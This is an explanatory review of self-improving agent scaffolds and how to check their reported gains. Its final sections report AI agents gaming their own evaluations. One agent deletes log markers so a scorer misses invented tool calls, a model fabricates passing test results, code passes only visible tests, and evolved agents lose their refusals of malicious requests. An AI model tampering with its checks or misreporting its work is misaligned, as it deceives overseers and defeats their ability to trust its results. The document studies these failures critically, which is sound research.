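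### A large gain on one benchmark and none on the next

Ren and colleagues did include the starting agent when they tested their own system, ELITE, against the other two. All the searches took place on SWE-bench Pro:

| Model and method | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
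| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus, starting agent | 33.3% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 48.3% | 54.0% | 58.0% |
| ELITE | 45.6% | 56.7% | 61.3% |

With DeepSeek, the two searches guided by test scores gained 16 or 17 tasks out of 60 on Pro and essentially nothing elsewhere. ELITE's results suggest that overfitting doesn't explain the whole difference, because ELITE never saw a score from Pro and still gained nearly three times as much there as on Verified. These Pro tasks apparently leave more room for a better scaffold to help, so it is safer to compare methods on the same benchmark. The Darwin machine's agent and ELITE's score about the same on Pro but ten points apart on Verified, and that gap held in all three runs of each agent.

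Ren and colleagues also swapped the scaffolds between DeepSeek and Qwen. Of the three scaffolds evolved with DeepSeek, ELITE's scored highest on every benchmark when Qwen ran it. When DeepSeek ran the scaffolds evolved with Qwen, ELITE's came first or second.

### RRSI: limiting what a search can fit

According to *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026), a search that reuses the same tasks can learn details of the benchmark, keep edits that scored well by luck, or pile up instructions and extra steps. Machine-learning engineers use regularization, a set of penalties and limits, to stop a model from fitting noise in its training data. *RRSI* applies the same idea to scaffold edits. The agent may change any part of the scaffold, but several rules restrict how it does so.

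One rule limits how many separate edits a child may combine. In round t of T, the limit, in whole edits, follows

b(t) = b_min + (b_max − b_min) · ½(1 + cos(πt/T))

In the 20-round coding search, the limit on edits per child falls from four to one. This lets early children try several coordinated changes and makes the effect of a single edit clear in late ones. The system also records every edit with its result so the model doesn't keep proposing failed ideas. After three rounds without real progress, it reserves one of the two children in a round for a part of the scaffold that no edit has touched.

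Before any test, a critic (another call to the same model) reads the changed code and rejects edits that contain task names, answers or other details of the search tasks. The researchers ran the unchanged scaffold several times and found that its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 varied by about three successes in 178 attempts. A child that passes the critic may not score below the best so far by more than this margin. If it gains more than the margin, it may use 10% more tokens than its parent, plus 25% for each additional success.

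For example, two children from the first round both added a check before the agent finishes. One gained seven successes and passed because it used 130% more tokens, within its limit of 185% more. The other gained three successes and used 26% more tokens, but it failed because a gain of three could be noise.

The pruner lists a scaffold component for deletion when edits to it have brought no gain for four or five rounds.

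These are the gains over the starting scaffold, in points:

| Model | Search tasks | Gain | Other benchmarks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 14.1 | SWE-bench Verified | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 6.0 | SWE-bench Verified | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Harvey LAB (legal work) | 1.1 | JobBench, GDPval, APEX-Agents (office work) | 4.7, 3.5, 3.7 |
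| Claude Opus 4.8 | EngDesign (engineering) | 4.9 | Frontier-Eng (engineering) | 4.3 |

The largest gain was 14.1 points on the tasks used in the search and 4.7 points on another benchmark, but the difference doesn't measure overfitting because the two gains come from different models and different kinds of work. In coding, most of the gain didn't carry over to the new benchmarks. In office work, the gains were larger on the new benchmarks than on the search tasks, where the starting scaffold already scored 89.4%.

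The comparison with other methods is more informative. Meta-Harness is a 2026 system in which a coding agent rewrites a scaffold after reading the code, scores and logs of all earlier versions. Xia and colleagues ran it and TTHE on the same legal tasks, with the same number of candidates:

| Scaffold | Legal search tasks | Average of the three office benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 89.4 | 39.7 |
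| TTHE | 91.1 | 38.0 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 40.6 |
| RRSI without its limits | 92.8 | 40.3 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 |

The final scaffolds help explain the scores. Meta-Harness added a 730-word working method that restated how the legal benchmark grades documents. TTHE added about 8,500 words, some of which applied only to documents with tracked changes. RRSI accepted four of 32 candidate edits, including three small checks that are useful for almost any document because they read the finished file and report what is missing, such as a figure from the source documents.

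A second, independent search gave an office average of 43.7, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky run. Part of the gain comes from extra computation, since the agent used 2.42 million tokens per attempt, up from 1.56 million. It is also unclear how much the critic contributes. In the coding search it screened 38 candidates and rejected only one, whose edit was labeled with the wrong component. The ablations remove the rules in groups, so they don't isolate the critic's effect.

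### Strong agents are easier to harm

RRSI did less well when another group tested it. *TransHarness* reports a comparison in which each method started from mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, searched for improvements on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and was tested on DeepSWE. No RRSI candidate passed RRSI's own acceptance rule. The researchers tested the best-scoring candidate anyway, and it gained 0.3 points, the same as Self-Harness. Meta-Harness gained 2.0 points on the search tasks but lost 4.1 on DeepSWE.

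The starting agent already solved 73.2% of DeepSWE, and the paper gives a simple formula for why that matters. If p is the starting success rate, r the share of failures that the new scaffold fixes and q the share of successes that it breaks, the change in score is

Δ = (1 − p) · r − p · q

If an agent starts by solving 20% of its tasks, as the Darwin machine did, a new scaffold raises the success rate as long as the share of successes it breaks is less than four times the share of failures it fixes. If the agent starts at 73.2%, the share of successes broken must be less than about 0.37 times the share of failures fixed. Meta-Harness's scaffold turned failures into successes in 12.7% of attempts and successes into failures in 16.8%. Some of those reversals would also occur between two runs of an unchanged agent, so both figures overstate the effect of the edits.

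TransHarness's own method gives the agent advice only in certain situations, such as when it is about to weaken a test. The advice covers what to check but doesn't prescribe a solution. The method gained 3.2 points on DeepSWE, though the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.4 to 8.8. Versions built from only 25 or 50 search tasks scored below the starting agent, which suggests that a search needs a fairly broad set of tasks for its lessons to apply elsewhere.

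Another remedy is to keep general edits separate from benchmark-specific ones. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a system that does this and loads only the general edits on a new benchmark. When scaffolds evolved on each of two secure-coding benchmarks were tested on the other, scores rose from 42.9% to 57.1% and from 46.7% to 70.0%. With Meta-Harness's scaffolds, scores fell to 39.3% and 36.7%. Judging from the percentages, each benchmark probably had only about 30 tasks, so the larger gain is more convincing.

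### Whether a good scaffold belongs to one model

A scaffold may transfer poorly between models even if the search that produced it worked well. Developers train models to use particular tools and formats, and each model tends to make different mistakes, so the best scaffold for one may be wrong for another. Even Xia and colleagues, who want edits that transfer, describe the best scaffold as tied to a specific model, which means repeating the engineering with every model release.

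Most direct tests nevertheless find some transfer. Besides RRSI and the scaffold from Lin and colleagues, they include those in *HarnessCompass* (2026), *AutoSaddler* (2026) and *MemoHarness* (2026):

| Scaffold | Model in the search | New model | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | five others | +2.3 to +10.1 points |
| *HarnessCompass* | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0% to 73.8% |
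| *AutoSaddler* | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% to 35.6% |
| Meta-Harness, same test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% to 30.2% |
| *MemoHarness* (18 tasks) | GPT-5.3-Codex | six others | +3.8 to +23.3 points |
| RRSI | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 11.2% to 14.6% |

Several of these scaffolds started from a very simple version, which almost any competent scaffold will beat with almost any model. A harder test is whether the details carry over. Fixes for common tool errors should help most models, while fixes for one model's quirks should help only that model. In HarnessDev, GPT-5.5's revisions helped GPT-5.5 but lowered Gemini's score, so they may have been mostly fixes for GPT-5.5's own quirks.

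Studies that run several models in several fixed scaffolds also find that the match between model and scaffold matters, though the evidence is weaker than the titles suggest. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct rules. Of the four, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next followed the rules most often when a reviewer checked its work (93.6%) and least often when it had to search for the rules itself (82.1%). But the test of whether scaffold effects differ between models gave p = 0.07, and the paper calls the evidence suggestive.

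In the TransHarness baselines, whether a model did better in its developer's scaffold or a generic one depended on the benchmark. On DeepSWE, the DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models all scored 2 to 10 points higher in the generic mini-SWE-agent than in their developers' scaffolds. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, all three did better in their developers' scaffolds than in the generic Terminus 2. If fit with the model were the main factor, they should have done better in their developers' scaffolds on both benchmarks. For these models, the kind of task seems to matter at least as much as who built the scaffold.

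If good scaffolds are general, an old evolved scaffold should still beat the starting one when a new model comes out, and a fresh search should add little. If they are model-specific, the old scaffold should help little or even do harm, and a fresh search should clearly beat it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 40 points in a scaffold evolved with its predecessor, which supports the general view, but that gain was measured against a very weak starting agent. Today's better starting scaffolds already include the exact-text editor that probably accounted for much of the gain, so any remaining improvements are more likely to be model-specific. A team that changes models can check at modest cost whether its old evolved scaffold still helps by running the new model in both that scaffold and a plain one before paying for another search.

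## Checking that a reported improvement is real

A gain that disappears on a new benchmark may have been specific to the old one, or it may never have existed. A reader can often tell which by doing some arithmetic on the published scores and asking a few questions about how the researchers got them.

### Noise

If an agent can solve a share p of all tasks of some kind, its score on n tasks drawn at random has a standard error of

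SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If an agent's true success rate is 50%, the standard error of its measured score is about 6.5 percentage points on 60 tasks and 3.5 on 200. About one score in twenty lands more than two standard errors from the true rate, so a score of 50% on 60 tasks is consistent with any true rate from roughly 37% to 63%.

When two agents attempt the same tasks, only the tasks on which their results differ are evidence of which agent is better. If b is the fraction of the n tasks that only the child solves, and c is the fraction that only its parent solves, the child's gain is b − c, with a standard error of about √((b + c)/n). A typical edit in the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs fixed seven tasks and broke six, a gain of one task with a standard error of 3.6 tasks.

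Measuring a small gain properly takes many more attempts. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that moves through rooms to carry out tasks and edits itself after practising. The researchers ran the edited and unedited agents 48 times on each task outside the practice set, with the same random seeds for both. The completion rate rose from 41.6% to 45.2%, with a 95% interval for the gain of 1.9 to 5.2 points. In 15.5% of the paired attempts a failure became a success, and in 11.9% a success became a failure. By the formula above, a gain of this size needs about 850 independent pairs to reach two standard errors. On 60 tasks, the same improvement would have been a gain of two tasks with a standard error of four.

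Repeating the same tasks removes only part of the noise. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested scaffolds on the 30 questions of a mathematics contest. One scaffold's accuracy had a standard deviation of more than a percentage point, even with ten attempts per question. They recommend at least 300 attempts for a final result, which on this contest means ten per question. Even then, the result may not show how well the agent does on contest questions in general, because every attempt is at one of the same 30 questions.

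The same limit applies to repeated searches. Ren and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine three times with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the final agents scored 85.0%, 86.7% and 88.3% on the 60 search tasks. Those scores have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, but drawing 60 tasks at random would by itself give a standard error of 4.4 points. The scores are close partly because all three runs used the same tasks, so their spread doesn't measure how much the scores would vary with a different set of 60.

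### The luck of the winner

Reporting the best-scoring version from a search adds a bias on top of the noise. Suppose a search produces 80 versions, none of its edits has any effect, and every version has a true success rate of 40%. On 50 tasks, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/50), or 6.9 points. Any given version has a 1.6% chance of solving 28 or more of the 50 tasks, but there is a nearly three in four chance that at least one of the 80 will.

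On average, the best of K equally good versions scores about

p + κ · √(p(1 − p)/n)

where κ is the average value of the largest of K random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 80 draws κ is about 2.43, so the best version scores about 40 + 2.43 × 6.9 = 57%. A team could therefore report a rise from 40% to 57% without having made a single useful edit. The same formula gives these average best scores for other searches in which every version has a true rate of 40%:

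| Versions tested | 50 tasks each | 200 tasks each | 500 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47% | 44% | 42% |
| 16 | 52% | 46% | 44% |
| 80 | 57% | 48% | 45% |

The formula treats the versions' results as independent. But versions of one agent tend to fail on the same hard tasks, which keeps their scores closer together, so the bias in a real search is usually smaller than in the table.

The bias remains even when some edits help. If the true rates vary around 40% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 6.9 points, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(5² + 6.9²), or 8.5 points, and the highest of 80 scores is about 61%. Only about a third of its lead over the average is real (5²/(5² + 6.9²)), so the true rate behind it is about 47%.

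In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect in small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions and solving school mathematics. After each run, they compared the score used to choose instructions with accuracy on 600 held-out items. In a preregistered study, that score was 13 to 20 points too high when the search used 16 items, and 1 to 5 points too high when it used 256. Validation scores also overstated the gains from established optimizers, by as much as 26 points for GEPA and 7 points for MIPROv2 with 16 validation items.

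Hu and Tang tested several stricter rules for accepting edits, including one that chose an edit using half of the items and accepted it only if the improvement held on the other half. None of them reliably led to better final instructions than keeping whichever version scored higher.

Scoring the winner on fresh tasks, which played no part in choosing it, removes the bias from the reported gain. The bias comes from using the same results to choose the winner and to measure it. On fresh tasks, the winner is as likely to be unlucky as lucky, so the version that scored 57% in the example would average 40%. Hu and Tang found that scoring both the starting and the final instruction on 64 new items removed the average bias. A single estimate of the gain was still off by about 6 points because 64 items is a small sample.

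Tasks also stop being fresh once their scores influence a choice, as happened with the second group of tasks in Self-Harness.

Gideoni and colleagues show that much of a reported gain can disappear on retesting. They compared three ways of designing scaffolds for GPT-4.1 nano: ADAS, an evolutionary program called ShinkaEvolve, and random sampling, in which a model writes 50 scaffolds independently and the best one is kept. They ran each search on the 2024 contest questions, with three attempts per question, and tested the winners on the 2025 questions. All three winners scored more than 10 points lower on the 2025 questions. A simple vote among several answers dropped only about 5 points, so the newer questions were probably harder, but that explains only part of the winners' drop. When the researchers ran the winners ten times on the 2024 questions, they also scored lower than during the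 search.

Their remedy is to retest the top fifth of the scaffolds more thoroughly before choosing one. They estimate this costs about half as much as testing every scaffold thoroughly. Random sampling with this extra step found a better scaffold than any of the original searches did, but that scaffold performed only about as well as a vote among ten answers.

### Leaks and contamination

Testing on held-out tasks doesn't show that an improvement is real if information about those tasks has reached the agent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 was given the hidden tests for the task it was diagnosing, so an edit could in principle have put an answer from those tests into the agent's code.

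Zhang and colleagues point out that the evolved features also help with other models, benchmarks and tasks, which copied answers would not. Manual inspection supports this, since all six edits in the winning lineage are general features, such as a better editor. A copied answer should also help most with the task it came from, but He's analysis of the logs found no such advantage. The agent that wrote each edit had little opportunity to copy answers, because it saw only o1's proposal.

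A vaguer leak is harder to rule out. By reading many hidden tests, o1 could have learned what SWE-bench's tests usually check for, and advice based on that would help with every task in the benchmark. The comparison by He can't detect an advantage that all the tasks share, so detecting it requires a test on a different benchmark. The agent's improvement on Polyglot is some evidence against such a leak.

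Some systems draw on outside material. *Agentic Harness Engineering*, by Lin and colleagues, normally includes an "explore agent" that retrieves scaffolds already tuned to the benchmark. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* disabled this agent when retesting the system, so that any gain had to come from the system's own search.

The base model may also have seen the benchmark during training. Zhang and colleagues considered this likely for SWE-bench and less likely for Polyglot, which fewer people use. Such contamination distorts comparisons of scaffolds less than comparisons of models, because the parent and child agents call the same model, with the same memorized answers. But a prompt that helps the model recall a published fix would still raise the score without helping on new bugs, and a task the model has memorized can't be used to tell whether one scaffold is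 better than another.

SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable to this problem in 2026. Its tasks come from public projects, and the bugs and their fixes were online before any of the current models were trained. The best models now solve about 95% of the tasks, so a gain of a few points depends on only a handful of them. It is hard to tell whether a model worked out those fixes or remembered them.

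Tasks that appeared after the model's training data ends are safer tests. GPT-4.1 nano's training data ends in June 2024, so it can't contain the 2025 contest questions that Gideoni and colleagues used as their test. It may well contain the 2024 questions, so memorization could explain part of the drop between the two years.

### What the gain is compared with

A gain depends as much on the starting agent as on the final one. Zhang and colleagues began with a very simple agent to make self-improvement easy to see. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but a team with a good scaffold can learn little from it about how much it would gain. In Ren and colleagues' tests on SWE-bench Pro, ELITE gained more than twice as much when it started from that simple agent as when it started from the established mini-swe-agent, though the base models differed.

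A starting score of zero, such as the first hyperagent's score on paper review, may mean only that the answers were in the wrong format. Fixing the format by hand before measuring the baseline would make the comparison fairer.

Methods can also start with different amounts of help. By default, ShinkaEvolve's prompt for packing circles into a square includes the best known result and several hints about good arrangements. Gideoni and colleagues found that ShinkaEvolve reached its best published packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in one of three with a plain description of the problem. Comparing it with a method that lacked the hints would make ShinkaEvolve's search look better than it is.

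Researchers often compare their system with scores from someone else's paper. *MetaShare* (2026), which describes a successor to Hyperagents, is unusually clear about this. It states that its researchers reran the baseline on only two kinds of task, including Polyglot, and calls those two the controlled comparisons. The other comparisons deserve less weight. The researchers also ran five complete searches per configuration, each from the same starting agent, so the spread in the results includes differences between searches.

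#### Spending the same budget on more attempts

An evolved scaffold should also beat the original scaffold with the same budget for extra attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* reports such a comparison on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each method could attempt every task five times. In one experiment the methods had no access to the benchmark's tests, so a model had to choose among parallel attempts, while methods that worked in sequence returned their last attempt. In the other, a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed. The scores are averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini:

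| Method | Without the tests | With the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One scaffold evolved for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Scaffold revised separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Extra attempts explain the evolved scaffold's apparent improvement better than the edits do. With the tests, it seems to have gained more than 11 points over the starting scaffold, but running the starting scaffold five times without changes gained 14 points. On a single attempt, the evolved scaffold scored 69.7%, about 2 points above the starting one.

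This comparison leaves out the main advantage of a better scaffold, which is that a team pays for the search only once, while five attempts cost five times as much on every future task. That advantage depends on the scaffold improving results on new tasks, so the researchers also evolved scaffolds on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose among them, and tested the winners on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the search. A test on only 34 tasks could have missed a gain of a few points, and the search ran for just five rounds, compared with the Darwin machine's 80 iterations. The result is still fairly strong evidence that the improvement on the search tasks came mostly from repeated attempts.

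Scaffold changes did much better on long games. On ARC-AGI-3, the researchers gave each method 2,000 actions per game and started from a scaffold that was already good. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it only revised its play, and 77.5 when it could also rewrite its memory, skills and tools for that game. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2 in the same comparison. On five other games with a 12-hour limit, the gains were smaller, from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4. These results show that plain repetition doesn't always do best under a fair budget. But each scaffold was tailored to one game, so they don't show that a single scaffold would help with all of them.

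#### Edits that learn nothing

Another useful baseline keeps the search but removes its ability to learn from earlier results. Gideoni and colleagues tested this with random sampling, in which the model writes each scaffold without seeing the others. On the contest questions, a scaffold from ShinkaEvolve had a 49% chance of outscoring the one from random sampling, so it had no advantage. El and colleagues got a similar result for ADAS, whose designer did no better when it could read all of its earlier designs.

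Nobody has run the Darwin Gödel Machine with random edits, but its run without an archive comes close to testing unselected edits. That run barely improved on the starting agent. He calculated that a result this low would have been unlikely if the working edits had added an average of even half a point each. The estimate depends on assumptions about noise, but it is consistent with his simulation of edits with no average benefit.

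He cites experiments by Melcer and colleagues in which prompt optimization worked about as well when the feedback was deliberately wrong. A search can evidently succeed for reasons other than the one its designers give.

### Which part produced the gain

A final score combines the effects of several things, and each needs its own comparison:

| Possible source of the gain | Comparison that isolates it |
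|---|---|
| Extra attempts | The same number of attempts, with every edit discarded |
| Selection by score | The same edits, with survivors picked at random |
| Self-editing | The same search, with a fixed but competent designer |
| The content of the feedback | The same editor, reading about a different failure |
| A stronger base model | The old and new scaffolds, each run with both models |

*Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) tests an agent that returns to the same tasks several times and can update a playbook between visits. For comparison, the researchers ran the same model but discarded every update, so each visit began with an empty playbook. On AppWorld, keeping the updates raised the score by 10.5 points after two visits (standard error 4.1). On a set of software bugs, it raised the score by 9.0 points after three visits (standard error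 4.0). On the code-breaking game Mastermind, the advantage faded after the third visit, and by the eighth the agent without updates was slightly ahead. The updates helped, but on some tasks a few more attempts would have worked just as well.

To measure the effect of selection, researchers should generate edits as usual but choose which to keep without using their scores. The Darwin machine's run without an archive only approximates this. ELITE's variants, which chose among seven edits with or without test scores, come closer.

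The effect of self-editing is the hardest to isolate. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiment compared self-editing with a fixed designer, but the fixed designer had poor tools and produced fewer working agents, which left fewer candidates to select from. A better experiment would use a competent fixed designer and continue both searches until they had produced the same number of working agents. If self-editing still won, its edits would have to be better, not just less likely to break the agent.

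In a second study with small models, He tested whether an editor uses its feedback by keeping the failed question the same and varying the feedback. Qwen3-4B fixed the question 20 percentage points more often when the feedback described that failure than when it described another failure in the same category. For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant. Fixing the chosen question did not reliably improve accuracy on held-out questions, so an editor that learns from a failure may still not produce a better agent.

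Separating the scaffold's effect from the base model's takes four scores, one for each pairing of old or new scaffold with old or new model. The Darwin machine's starting agent solved 20.0% of the SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19.0% with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its evolved agent solved 50.0% and 59.5% with the same two models. Switching to the newer model lowered the score by 1 point in the old scaffold and raised it by 9.5 points in the new one. From the 20.0% and 59.5% alone, a reader couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the scaffold, the model, or the combination of the two.

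Even a gain that clearly comes from the scaffold can mean either that the agent can solve new tasks or that it solves the same tasks more efficiently. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) illustrates this with a program that repairs small logic circuits by trying out candidates. When the program used the errors from failed candidates to rule out others, it needed an average of about 10 checks instead of 1,094, but it could repair exactly the same 2,187 circuits as before. Under a limit of 100 checks, it would have seemed far more capable. It could repair additional circuits only when it was allowed to edit more parts of a circuit. Evaluators can test for this difference in an agent by giving the starting version many more attempts. If it eventually solves the same tasks as the new version, the new scaffold has made the agent more efficient and reliable, which may be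 all a user needs, but it hasn't enabled the model to do anything new.

### A checklist

1. **Size:** Is the gain more than twice its standard error, given the number of tasks?
2. **Fresh tasks:** Did the researchers test both the starting and the final agent on tasks that had influenced no choice during the search?
3. **Leaks:** Could any part of the system see the hidden tests, the answers or a scaffold tuned to the benchmark?
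4. **Contamination:** Are the tasks newer than the base model's training data?
5. **Starting point:** Does the starting agent give valid answers, and how does it compare with a good public scaffold?
6. **Equal terms:** Did the competing methods have the same models, hints and budget, and did the researchers run them themselves?
7. **Repeated attempts:** Does the new scaffold beat the old one when both cost the same to run?
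8. **Repeated searches:** How many complete searches did the researchers run, and do they report all of them?
9. **Cause:** If the paper credits self-editing, did the system beat a competent designer that stayed fixed?

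## Detecting and limiting reward hacking

The checks so far work only if logs and scores accurately record what an agent did. A self-editing agent's records may be inaccurate, because the code that logs its tool calls and reports its test results is part of the scaffold it rewrites. A prompt optimizer can find wording that exploits a flaw in the scorer, but it can't change the program that runs the model and records the results. An edit to the scaffold can raise the score by changing the records without improving the agent's work. The search then treats that edit like any other improvement, and later versions inherit it.

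Reward hacking can happen without any intention to cheat, because a search that keeps whatever scores highest will also keep a reward hack it finds by accident.

### The missing markers

The best-documented case began with an ordinary fault in the base model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In very long conversations, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text instead of requesting the tool. In one Darwin Gödel Machine log that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, the model reported that six tests of Django's database shell had passed in 0.001 seconds and explained what each one verified, although none had run. Sakana AI points out that the invented log then became part of the conversation, so the agent later treated its code as tested.

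The researchers ran a separate search of 150 iterations to try to stop the agent from inventing tool calls. Each version attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could earn up to two points on each. It earned one point if the log contained no invented tool calls and, only then, a second if it used a tool in every call to the model. To make invented calls detectable, the agent's code wrote markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. The scorer looked for these markers in the model's own text, where they would appear only if the model was imitating a tool call. The agent had instructions not to change the markers and couldn't see the scoring functions while editing itself.

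One version averaged 1.67 points, for a total of five out of a possible six, through real changes. Changes along its lineage first improved the logging so that invented tool calls were easier to spot, then deleted invented results from the model's text when no tool had run. The model can still invent results, but deleting them should keep them from misleading later steps.

Another version reached a perfect 2.0 after two edits, the second of which removed the markers. The scorer then detected no invented calls, although the model could still make them. The new code logged the same information under different labels, and a comment described the change as a switch to a "structured format". A reviewer who didn't know what the markers were for could easily have approved the change as tidying up.

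On scores alone, the search would have selected the version that fixed nothing. The team found the problem by reading the record of code changes. Zhang and colleagues also report that the agent gamed the scoring more often when it could read the scoring functions, though they give no rates. Hiding the functions evidently didn't prevent this, because the markers were in the agent's own code. The instruction to leave the markers alone may even have been a clue that they affected the score.

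### How often optimized code games its tests

One case is little evidence of how common reward hacking is. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a Weco AI study that Zhao, Srikanth, Wu and Jiang presented at an ICLR workshop in 2026, measured its frequency over thousands of 100-step runs. The agents improved other programs, not themselves, but used the same loop of editing, testing and building on what scored well.

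The first setting had 43 tasks in which the agent speeds up code for graphics chips. The agent saw how fast its code ran in isolation, while a hidden test measured whether the code also sped up the training of a complete model. The second had ten programming-contest problems, with a few visible test cases and a larger hidden set. The researchers counted a run as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden one didn't. By this measure, 73.8% of the chip-code runs and 46.8% of the contest runs were hacks. These are the rates without any countermeasure:

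| Model | Chip code | Contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

Some of the runs contained real exploits, such as code that switched off the calculations needed for training or worked only for the input sizes in the visible test. But the definition also covers runs in which the agent didn't cheat. For example, a faster component may make no measurable difference to a long training run, and noise alone could then put the hidden result at or below the baseline. The rates are better read as how often a visible gain failed to carry over to the hidden test than as how often an agent cheated.

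Longer searches made the problem worse. On the chip code, the gap between the share of tasks with a gain on the visible test and the share with a real gain grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. Searches probably find the easy real improvements early, then find more and more changes that help only on the visible test.

The researchers also tried having the model review its own search for signs of hacking and feeding any warning into later prompts. The table shows the average rate for the three models:

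| When the model reviewed its search | Chip code | Contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every visible improvement | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped while reviewing 10% or 20% did not. There is no obvious reason for this, so the result may be luck. Reviewing every improvement makes more sense and did best on the chip code, but it had the worst result on the contest problems. On this evidence, self-review does not reliably limit reward hacking.

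The same team later built *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents write larger programs from specifications. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine them. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. For every tenfold increase in program size, the gap between visible and hidden scores in the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 points, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. In an extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests.

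The paper calls the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, but one of its examples suggests that this is too broad. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler under human supervision, using a different test suite. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. The hidden score was lower mostly because the compiler accepted invalid programs, which the suite used in its development never checked for. Nobody had gamed the tests, but the developers would have had the same false confidence as if someone had.

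### A search that reduced hacking

Selecting agents by their results on private data can also limit reward hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites an agent for machine-learning research. While working on a task, the agent sees only a public score. The search keeps a rewritten agent only if its solutions do better on private data, so it doesn't keep a version that merely exploits the public score.

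The researchers then tested the agents on chip code, which had played no part in the search. The starting agent's public gains proved worthless in 21 of 38 cases (55%), compared with 12 (32%) for the final agent and 15 (39%) for one that the company's engineers had developed over two years. The drop from 21 to 12 is about two standard errors, but the evidence is somewhat weaker than that suggests because the same piece of code appears in more than one case. The final agent's lead over the human-engineered one could easily be due to chance. Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites made the difference. One candidate is a reminder, now in every code-writing prompt, that the solution will be scored on private data and should be robust.

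The same run produced an edit that is harder to classify. The scoring script for one task crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. The researchers describe the patch as a repair, and it probably was one. But as with the missing markers, an agent had changed how its own work was scored in a way likely to raise the score. This time the new score was presumably more accurate, but judging that requires someone who understands the scorer.

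### Safety behavior after evolution

An agent can also get worse at something that no score measures. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues tested whether agents still refused harmful requests after improving at ordinary work. After a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B collected strategies from three rounds of SWE-bench Verified, its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share of requests it fulfilled harmfully rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so many of the new attempts evidently failed.

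Workflow search had a similar effect. The researchers ran AFlow for 20 rounds on harmless programming problems, and refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow used a harmless-looking method, generating three answers and choosing the best, but its selection step tended to pick a detailed harmful program over a vague one. Such a workflow can also refuse less often without any single call becoming less safe, because only one of the three answers has to comply. If each call refused independently 36.3% of the time, all three would refuse only about 5% of the time. The calls ran with little randomness, so they probably weren't independent, and this can be only part of the explanation.

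Adding a line to the prompt raised refusal rates a little. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself brought its refusal rate back up from 54.4% to 66.9%. A safety reminder in AFlow's selection step raised its rate from 5.6% to 13.1%.

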